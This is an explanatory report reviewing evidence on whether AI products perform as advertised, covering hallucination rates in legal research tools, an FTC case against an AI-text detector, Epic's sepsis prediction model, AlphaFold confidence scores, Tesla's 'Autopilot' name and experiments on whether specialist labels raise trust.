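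The researchers put the questions to three products that use RAG. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searched large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, which Thomson Reuters also owns, searched only a library of practice guides written by the company's lawyers. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the same questions without a search tool, telling it to cite case law and not to hedge unless it had to. Westlaw's product appeared to run on GPT-4 too, so comparing the two came close to testing one model with and without a legal search engine.

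The researchers graded every answer by hand. They first checked whether the answer was correct and, if it was, whether its sources supported it. One false statement made an answer incorrect. They combined the two grades into three labels, which their example about same-sex marriage illustrates.

| Answer to "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?" | Label |
|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
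| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| No | Hallucinated |

The fourth answer states the law correctly but counts as a hallucination because the cited case doesn't support it. The labels were fairly consistent. Another grader, who labelled 48 of the answers without seeing the original labels, gave the same label 85.4% of the time.

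In the results below, the last column leaves out the incomplete answers and is calculated from the other figures.

| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

*Rupp Pfalzgraf Cuts Motion Prep by 75% Using Lexis+ AI* (Blake, 2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. All three legal products hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI kept its rate low mainly by not answering. When Magesh and colleagues counted only direct answers, neither Thomson Reuters product was significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4, and only Lexis+ AI gave clearly better answers.

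Length explains part of the difference between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a longer answer contains more statements that could be false. Suppose that every word carried the same independent risk of error. Stretching Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would then raise its hallucination rate from 21% to about 31%:

*1 − (1 − 0.21)^(350/219) ≈ 0.31*

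Westlaw's rate was 44%, so on this rough estimate length accounts for a little under half of the gap.

The products also failed in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, so its search had often found relevant documents that the model then misread. In one answer, Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court had only been describing an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant.

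### What "hallucination-free" meant

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, said its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

These claims are easier to defend if "hallucination" means only an invented source. Dahn went on to talk about made-up case names and statutes, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). Jeffrey Pfeifer, the chief product officer of LexisNexis's legal business, told LawNext that "linked" meant a user could open the source through a hyperlink, and that a missing link was a sign the company couldn't validate the citation. Under that definition, every link could open a real case while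 one answer in six still misstated the law or misused a source.

For example, Lexis+ AI cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a new section of Missouri law made it a misdemeanour to sleep or camp on state land without permission. The citation is correct and the opinion describes that law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that case. A lawyer who relied on the answer could have wrongly told a client that they were committing a crime.

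An invented case is easy to expose because a search for its name finds nothing. *Byrd* is a real case, so a lawyer who clicks on the link finds a genuine opinion that discusses the camping law. That looks like confirmation unless she reads as far as the court's decision. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by the study's authors, argues that this kind of error may be more harmful than an invented case because it can lead users to trust the output too much. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which a source must support the claim for the right jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings.

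The type of error affects how many mistakes a lawyer catches when checking. Suppose a general model gives 20 wrong answers in 100, and 15 of them cite cases that don't exist. A legal tool gives 12 wrong answers in 100, all citing real cases. A lawyer who checks only that each case exists will catch 15 of the general model's errors and miss the other five. She will miss all 12 of the legal tool's errors, even though the legal tool is more accurate.

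Some of Westlaw's errors were hard to check because its tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law, which would leave the statements most likely to be false without a source.

A buyer who believed the advertising in 2024 could have chosen the more accurate tool and still trusted it too much. Suppose she expected 98% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 60% of GPT-4's to be free of hallucinations. The measured figures were 83% and 57%, so she would have been right to prefer Lexis+ AI, but she would have overestimated it by 15 percentage points and GPT-4 by only three. As a result, she would have checked its answers too little. If she had also expected 98% from Westlaw's tool, which avoided hallucinations in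 67% of its answers, she would have overestimated it by 31 points.

### The argument over the wrong product

The first version of the study, published in May 2024, included only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. Critics objected that this compared LexisNexis's main research tool with a guide to legal practice. Thomson Reuters agreed. In the company's *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, a senior vice president, wrote that it hadn't built Ask Practical Law AI for researching cases and statutes, and had designed it to decline questions outside its own library. That design would explain many of the incomplete answers.

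The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused their three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. They also noted that the company marketed Practical Law as a source of accurate answers "across all major practice areas". Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and they ran the questions on the Westlaw tool in the last week of May.

The right product was more accurate than the wrong one, at 42% against 20%, but it hallucinated almost twice as often. Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy, "based on how our customers use it" (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024).

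Both figures could be right if customers ask easier questions. Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose and say that their rates don't estimate how often the tools hallucinate in ordinary use. But customers' questions would have to be much easier. If the tool answered 42% of questions as hard as the study's accurately and all others perfectly, its overall accuracy would reach 90% only if no more than about 17% of customers' questions were that hard. A difference in grading might explain the rest of the gap. Nobody outside the company could check, because it didn't publish its test data.

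LexisNexis also objected to the study. Pfeifer said that the researchers had defined hallucination broadly, that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate, and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. The company nevertheless advertised the results. On June 1, its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) announced that Lexis+ AI gave accurate responses at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. The product was Ask Practical Law AI, although Stanford had updated its summary two days earlier to include the Westlaw tool, and Lexis+ AI's rate was about one and a half times that tool's.

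### Later comparisons

Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published its first report on legal tools in February 2025. It compared four products with lawyers on tasks such as summarising documents, but did not include a general model. LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research after Vals AI had written the report, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Vals AI held back the legal research results for a separate study.

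That study, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), did include a general product. In July 2025, it tested ChatGPT and three legal tools from smaller companies (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 questions about American law. Large law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing which product had produced them.

The legal tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy. These averages include partial credit, so they aren't comparable with the 65% and 42% from the 2024 test. The legal tools scored six points higher on whether they cited valid and relevant sources. That criterion made up 40% of the overall score, so the difference added about 2.4 points to their overall score. ChatGPT, which searched the open web, scored higher on sources only for questions that needed the most recent information. When it couldn't find a judgment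 or a statute, it often said so and then answered from its training data, which earned it some marks, though a lawyer might have preferred no answer.

By mid-2025, a general product with web search had caught up with these legal tools on accuracy, though not on citations. The result may not extend to the market leaders. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reported that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and that vLex agreed to enter its Vincent AI but withdrew before publication. Vals AI lets every vendor withdraw before results appear, which skews the published results towards products that did well. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer.

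Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested Westlaw and Lexis without needing the vendors to opt in. They looked at one feature, the 50-state survey, which lawyers use to see how a rule varies across the country. Both companies advertise it as turning days or weeks of work into a quick search. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a given state had a given unemployment insurance rule, and compared the answers with tables compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor.

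| | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers that were right | Share of existing rules found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best general model with ordinary RAG | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

The general model scored clearly higher than Westlaw and about the same as Lexis+ AI, but the general model's score came from an earlier study that didn't include the newest models. The two commercial products made opposite mistakes. Westlaw answered yes too often, and half of its positive answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the rules that the Department of Labor had listed. A lawyer surveying state laws would need to distrust Westlaw when it reports a rule and Lexis+ AI when it doesn't find one. A single accuracy figure for each product wouldn't show this difference.

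STARA, which had the best score, is also a specialised tool. Stanford researchers, some of them involved in this study, built it to preserve the structure of a legal code and to attach definitions and cross-references to each provision before the model reads it. This kind of specialisation seems to have helped a great deal, but the comparison favours STARA in some respects. Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it. They also found that the official tables had missed some rules. Correcting for this raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but they made the correction only for STARA, so the commercial products may have been right more often than the table indicates.

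General models have improved since the 2024 test mainly because they can now look things up. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 413 research questions written by practising lawyers and let them search the web and CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions. An answer passed only if it met all the lawyers' criteria, about nine per question, and all its cited sources checked out.

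Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 42.9% of the questions with search tools and 8.7% without them. All 13 models did worse without the tools, which suggests that much of the legal products' advantage over GPT-4 in 2024 came from giving a model material to search, and a free database now supplies part of that material. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the pass rate on the benchmark rose quickly, from 48% in July 2026 to 55% in October.

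Answers that failed could still be partly right. Claude's pass rate was near 50%, but it earned 85.4% of the available marks when Drozdov and colleagues allowed partial credit. For example, if an answer had an independent 90% chance of meeting each of nine criteria, it would meet all nine only 39% of the time. But across all the models, 29.5% of answers missed at least one of the criteria that the lawyers had weighted most heavily. The models also did worse when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities, passing 20.4% of the time compared with 29.9% on other questions.

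Searching doesn't guarantee accurate citations either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations didn't fall consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

*Legal Research Bench* included no specialised product, so it doesn't show whether Westlaw's or LexisNexis's private databases would have done better than the free one. LexisNexis now sells Lexis+ AI as Lexis+ with Protégé, and Thomson Reuters sells CoCounsel Legal. No independent test appears to have compared either product's research assistant with a current general model. In Alexander (2026), *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Thomson Reuters describes having experienced attorneys review CoCounsel Legal's work on 50 complex tasks from its own benchmark, CoCoBench. The company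 chose both the tasks and the product, so this is weak evidence for a buyer comparing vendors.

The shortage of evidence extends beyond these two companies. Williams reviewed the independent research in July 2026 and found that studies appeared slowly, covered few products and measured different things. None of the commercial results he found took account of the type of document or the jurisdiction. A lawyer can't tell from the present evidence whether a specialised research tool gives more accurate answers than a good general model with access to case law. The best-supported advantage of specialised tools is in citations, but the evidence for it is limited to three small vendors in July 2025.

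### Errors that reached court

Courts have dealt with at least two sets of filings linked to Thomson Reuters products. In *United States v. Farris*, decided on April 3, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit considered a brief prepared with CoCounsel (LLRX, *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, 2026). The lawyer seems to have used the tool after Thomson Reuters released a new version in August 2025, so the 2024 test doesn't cover it.

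The court found that the lawyer had submitted false quotations and misleading legal arguments because he had not verified the AI's output. The cases he cited were real, but the court held that this did not excuse him. He had relied on staff to supervise the AI's work instead of doing so himself or assigning another lawyer. The court based its decision on his duty to check every citation, which applies whatever tool a lawyer uses. It did not rule on whether CoCounsel is reliable, and one brief can't show how often the product invents quotations.

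The other case, which came before a federal court in October 2026, is weaker evidence about a product. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on a Westlaw AI tool for legal propositions without checking them. Conceding a failure to check makes the admission more believable, but naming the tool also shifts some of the blame onto it. A court can accept this account of where the propositions came from without examining what the tool wrote.

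Two cases are a small fraction of the total. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 matters in which AI hallucinations reached a court, 1,264 of them dating from 2026. When the worldwide count was just over 400, Afane and colleagues noted that most reported incidents came from consumer chatbots rather than legal research platforms.

Safer legal tools would explain that pattern, but it has other possible causes. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and unrepresented litigants prepare with each kind of tool. Some errors are also easier for courts to notice than others. An opposing lawyer who can't find a cited case will say so, while a real case cited for something it never decided may go unnoticed unless someone reads the case. If courts caught 80% of invented cases and 10% of misused real ones, 100 filings with each kind of error would produce 80 reported incidents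 of the first kind and 10 of the second.

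## Do single-purpose detectors and predictors perform as advertised?

The error rate of a program with one job, such as warning that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, is harder to dispute than that of a legal research tool, which can go wrong in many ways. Researchers can wait to see which patients fall ill, count the correct warnings, misses and false alarms, and compare the totals with the developer's claims. But those totals cover only the cases they tested, and the same program may do much worse on other patients or under another definition of the illness.

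### An AI-text detector and the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company, sold an online detector of AI-written text to marketers, students and others. Its website claimed that the detector was 98.3% accurate and that its training material included blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, disputed both claims. According to the FTC's August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company hadn't built the model behind its detector. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis on spotting machine-written academic text and had posted it online for anyone to use. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

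Workado's 98.3% came from the students' published test results on academic text. On other kinds of text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written samples. Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain-language text, but never tested it on such material. A customer who believed the advertisement would have overestimated the detector's accuracy on non-academic text by about 24 percentage points.

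When the FTC announced a proposed settlement in April 2025, it set the 98% claim against an accuracy of "just 53 percent", and an official said the product did no better than a coin toss. That undersells the detector. The 53% is the share of AI-written texts that it caught, and says nothing about how it treated human writing. If the 74.5% came from the same test, and half of the texts in that test were human, the share of human texts it classified correctly follows from the average:

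*(53.2 + x) ÷ 2 = 74.5, so x ≈ 96*

The detector was poor at catching AI text, but on these assumptions it wrongly flagged only about 4% of human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag half.

There is much less evidence of what Workado's customers believed. The same official said that consumers had trusted the detector, and the company's advertisements called it "one of the most trusted", but neither provided a measurement of that trust. Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use, so subscribers presumably expected the detector to work. The complaint doesn't give the number of subscribers or describe what they did with the results. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

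### The Epic sepsis model before and after its redesign

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems' record-keeping software, which many American hospitals use, includes a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses, staff get an alert.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, meaning that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

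The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the two figures differ largely because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Wong's team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. A model can do well on Epic's test by picking out patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and least need a warning. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the clinically meaningful one.

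The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned the new version.

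| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUC at the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

This time the results supported Epic's figures. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and it kept most of its advantage when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

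It still needed different alert thresholds at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour of a visit. The researchers left them out because Epic advises against using scores from that hour if a blood count isn't available. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Of every 100 patients with sepsis there, about 70 remained in the analysis, and the model flagged 60% of those, or about 42.

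Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 at a Massachusetts health system without showing clinicians its output. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis the researchers applied.

How a study counts predictions can matter more than how it defines sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested an untuned version 2 on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. They first used one score per patient, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When they instead tested hour by hour whether a high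 recent score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC fell to 0.62.

The hourly method is closer to the position of a doctor who must decide how to respond to an alert. The drop isn't always so steep. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 over the next four hours. The hospitals they studied had tuned the model, which may explain part of the difference.

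These studies measured how well the tools performed, but not how much doctors and nurses trusted the alerts. Several mention alert fatigue as a risk, but they didn't measure it either. Adoption is better documented. Epic told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025, organisations running 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Wong and colleagues add that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. Many hospitals have evidently relied on such tools without local evidence, but that doesn't show what their nurses think of the alerts.

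### Why most alerts can be false

Between 74% and 87% of the patients version 2 flagged at Wong's four health systems did not develop sepsis. Most of these false alarms occur because sepsis is rare. In Tuttle's hospitals, 3.3% of stays involved sepsis. With one score counted per patient, the model flagged 62% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not flag 87.6% of those without it (its specificity). The table applies those rates to 10,000 stays.

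| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 205 | 1,199 | 1,404 |
| No alert | 125 | 8,471 | 8,596 |
| Total | 330 | 9,670 | 10,000 |

Only 205 of the 1,404 alerts, or about 15%, are right. The model wrongly flags a fairly small share of healthy patients, but there are 29 times as many of them as there are patients with sepsis. The general formula for the share of alerts that are right is:

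*share right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

Prevalence is the share of all cases that have the condition. If half the patients had sepsis and the other two rates stayed the same, 83% of alerts would be right. A developer who tests a detector on equal numbers of positive and negative cases can therefore report a correct test result that is badly misleading on a hospital ward where fewer patients have the condition.

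Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The model in the table classifies 87% of stays correctly, but a program that never raised an alert would classify 97% correctly while missing every case.

Doctors and nurses should therefore trust an alert much less than its absence. An alert raises the chance of sepsis from 3.3% to about 15%, which may justify a closer look at the patient but not treatment by itself. Without an alert, the chance is about 1.5%. A nurse who checks alerts and finds that most are false isn't relying too little on the model, but she would be if she stopped checking.

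A model's error rates can also change along with prevalence when it is used on different patients. Among patients over 69 in Tuttle's study, 7.0% of stays involved sepsis. If the model's error rates had been the same as for all patients, 27% of its alerts would have been right. But it wrongly flagged 32% of the older patients without sepsis, compared with 12% of all patients without it, and only 13.7% of its alerts were right. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would have had to test the model on its own patients to find this out, because it couldn't have predicted it from the overall figures and its own sepsis rate.

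The same arithmetic applies to detecting AI-written essays. By the rates inferred above, Workado's detector catches 53% of AI text and wrongly flags 4% of human text. If 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, a detector with those rates will flag about 27 of them and about 40 that students wrote themselves, so a teacher who treats every flag as proof will be wrong more often than right.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

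Unlike sepsis alerts, AlphaFold's predictions come with an estimate of their reliability. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins, gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how closely the predicted structure around that point would match an experimental one. Scores above 90 count as very high confidence and those below 50 as very low.

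Jumper and colleagues (2021) introduced AlphaFold in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* and found that its confidence score was a good guide to measured accuracy. Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with data from X-ray crystallography, one of the main experimental methods. Many matched closely, but even some parts with very high scores differed from the experiment, both in the protein's overall shape and in local detail. AlphaFold's original predictions also left out the other molecules that bind to a protein and can change its shape. This matters to a chemist designing a drug, who needs the structure of the site where the drug will bind.

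The score is also easy to misapply. It describes local structure, so two sections of a protein can each score above 90 while their position relative to each other is uncertain. AlphaFold reports a separate estimate of the error in relative position.

It is harder to tell whether biologists act on these scores. The public AlphaFold database colours each structure by confidence, so users can hardly miss the low-confidence regions, but this shows only what they see. To measure reliance, researchers would have to find out whether biologists build on the high-scoring parts of a structure and check or discard the rest.

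### What "Autopilot" led drivers to think was safe

Researchers have directly measured what drivers believe about driver-assistance systems, which steer within a lane and control the car's speed but require the driver to watch the road throughout. In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, asked more than 2,000 drivers about five such systems. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that participants learned only the systems' names, not the makes of car or what the systems could do. Each participant judged which behaviours would be safe while using two of the systems, so about 800 people answered for each name. IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022) gives the results by behaviour.

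| Share who thought it safe | Autopilot (Tesla) | ProPilot Assist (Nissan) | Super Cruise (Cadillac) | Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel | 48% | 33% | 27% | 27% | 21% |
| Feet away from the pedals | 37% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 25% |
| Talking with a passenger | 68% | 60% | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The system's name made the most difference to whether people thought they could let go of the wheel, and it led them to rank the systems wrongly. Super Cruise was the only one of the five that didn't warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel, because it used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Yet people were much more likely to think hands-off driving was safe with Autopilot than with Super Cruise.

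This design nearly isolates the effect of a name. However, Autopilot was already famous, so some participants probably recognised it as Tesla's and answered from what they had heard about the cars. The survey also recorded opinions, and people don't necessarily do on a motorway what they call safe in a questionnaire.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a later study that asked drivers about the systems in their own cars. Most believed that they could make small steering adjustments without switching the system off, whether or not their car allowed it. But drivers whose cars did allow it were 40% to 48% less likely to say that they would take their hands off the wheel. The system's design was associated with how drivers expected to behave, even though most held the same belief about it.

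Evidence on the safety of such systems comes from other studies, mostly of other cars. IIHS (2024) found little sign that partial automation prevents crashes, based on BMW and Nissan vehicles that were five to 11 years old. Nissan Rogues with ProPilot Assist had a 62% lower rate of front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, compared with a 49% lower rate for those with only automatic braking and collision warnings. But the apparent benefit of ProPilot Assist was just as large on slow roads, where the system does little, and the differences were greatest in the dark. Cars with ProPilot Assist were more likely to have good headlights, which may account for much of the difference. The records also didn't show whether the system was on at the time of a crash. These results don't establish how safe Tesla's system is, or how well newer systems perform.

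The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Autopilot and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It attributed the gap to Autopilot doing too little to keep drivers engaged, given how freely they could use it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings. Because NHTSA's finding concerns drivers on real roads, it is stronger evidence of a practical problem than the survey, but it doesn't separate the effect of Autopilot's name from that of its design.

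In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing was misleading. Tesla's website had also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which the cars could not do, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The department gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the word in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, as California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports. It had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

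Tesla nevertheless sued in February 2026 to overturn the ruling, arguing that the department hadn't proved that consumers believed the cars could drive without supervision, EVMagz reported. The IIHS survey offers some support for the department, since nearly half the participants thought "Autopilot" meant they could let go of the wheel. But only 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap, compared with 3% for the other names. Most people who overestimated the system still seem to have thought it needed an awake driver.

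A federal appeals court ruled that buyers who sued Tesla over its self-driving claims couldn't proceed as a class, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The court found no evidence that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware.

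## Does calling an AI system a specialist make people trust it more?

A name such as "AI nurse" or "legal assistant" suggests that a system knows one subject well, whereas "Autopilot" suggests what a car can do. Specialist labels improved people's ratings in experiments with televisions and shopping websites. Experiments with AI advice have mostly found no such effect, including one that compared a specialist system directly with ChatGPT.

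### News televisions and wine websites

In the early 1990s the Stanford researchers Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass showed people news and entertainment programmes on two identical television sets. They told the viewers that they normally used one set for news and the other for entertainment. Viewers found the news "newsier" on the news set and the entertainment more entertaining on the entertainment set, according to the Stanford University News Service.

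Dourish describes the comparison in more detail in *The Media Equation*, a review of the 1996 book in which Reeves and Nass collected their experiments. Some people watched everything on a set labelled a "news and entertainment television". Others watched the news on a "news television" and the entertainment on an "entertainment television". Viewers of the specialist sets rated the same news as more informative and objective, and the same entertainment as more relaxing and enjoyable.

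A sign on a television can't improve the news it shows, but Dourish doubted that viewers were blindly following a rule. Reeves and Nass had themselves wondered whether people were thinking of specialist networks, and another of their experiments supported this. *Switching channels* (Leshner, Reeves and Nass, 1998) attached the label to the channel itself, and participants rated news stories from specialist news channels more highly than identical stories from generalist ones. A viewer who expects better journalism from a news network may be using what she knows about how networks pay for and schedule their programmes.

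In *Heuristic versus systematic processing of specialist versus generalist sources in online media* (2010), Yoon Jeon Koh and S. Shyam Sundar asked whether the same thing happens online, where a shopper might trust wine.com's advice about wine more than costco.com's. In one experiment, they had 140 people shop for wine on a site with a software assistant, or web agent. Shoppers who saw a specialist agent trusted it more than others trusted a generalist agent. They also trusted the website and its product descriptions more.

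In *Effects of specialization in computers, web sites, and web agents on e-commerce*, Koh and Sundar (2010) presented the agent, the website and the computer as either specialist or generalist, with about 15 of the 124 participants in each of the eight combinations. All three kinds of specialisation affected trust and the time people took to decide, and the effects depended on one another. The result for the computer is the strangest, because a computer presented as a wine specialist can show only the same pages as any other, whereas a wine website might employ people who know about wine.

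The proposed explanation is a mental shortcut called the authority heuristic. A shopper who sees the specialist label assumes that the source knows more about wine than a generalist would, so she accepts its recommendation without examining it closely. If she processed the information systematically, she would judge the description of the wine on its merits.

The shortcut could also lower trust in generalists. The Stanford News Service explained the television result by saying that people think less of "jacks of all trades, masters of none". An experiment that compares only specialist and generalist labels can't show whether the specialist label raises trust or the generalist label lowers it, so researchers would need to add a group that sees no label.

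These experiments are limited evidence about AI tools. Whether a programme is relaxing or a wine is worth buying is largely a matter of taste, so the experiments could not measure accuracy. The wine studies were also small. If half of the 140 shoppers saw each kind of agent, an effect had to be at least 0.47 standard deviations, which is fairly large, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Small studies also tend to overstate the effects they detect, because only large estimates reach statistical significance.

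### An "AI nurse" against ChatGPT

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, ran the most direct test of a specialist label on an AI system. In July 2025 they randomly assigned 1,502 American adults to one of three sources of health advice: "Nurse Dobson", a licensed nurse who answered through an online patient portal; an "AI nurse", a custom-trained system designed to simulate a health professional using medical data; or ChatGPT, which the researchers described as a general-purpose AI that isn't purpose-built for clinical use.

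Participants read three conversations in which a fictional person asked the participant's assigned source whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze their eggs to preserve fertility. The wording was the same for every source. The first two rows below cover the cholesterol and chest discomfort conversations, and the last two show ratings of the source after all three conversations.

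| | Human nurse | AI nurse | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Whether the patient should follow it (1–4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1–7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |
| Benevolence of the source (1–7) | 5.39 | 4.76 | 4.81 |

The human nurse scored higher than both AI sources on all four measures. The AI nurse scored slightly below ChatGPT on each, but none of the differences between the two AI sources was statistically significant (for credibility, P = 0.68). Landrum and colleagues had expected people to treat the AI nurse's medical training as a sign of expertise.

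The study was large enough for this null result to be informative. The margins of error around the two credibility scores imply that the true difference was between 0.21 points in ChatGPT's favour and 0.05 points in the AI nurse's (at 95% confidence). The human nurse scored 0.32 points higher than ChatGPT, so if the specialist label helped at all on average, it probably helped less than a fifth as much as being a human nurse did.

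The content of the advice mattered much more than which AI had supposedly given it. In the cholesterol and chest conversations, half the participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as cutting saturated fat or going straight to the emergency room. The others read advice that was also accurate but more surprising. This advice recommended full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates, and attributed the chest discomfort to acid reflux because the patient's circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

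Intuitive advice scored 3.46 for credibility and counterintuitive advice scored 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AI sources. Intuitiveness changed ratings of whether the patient should follow the advice by 0.28 points, while having a human source changed them by about 0.15.

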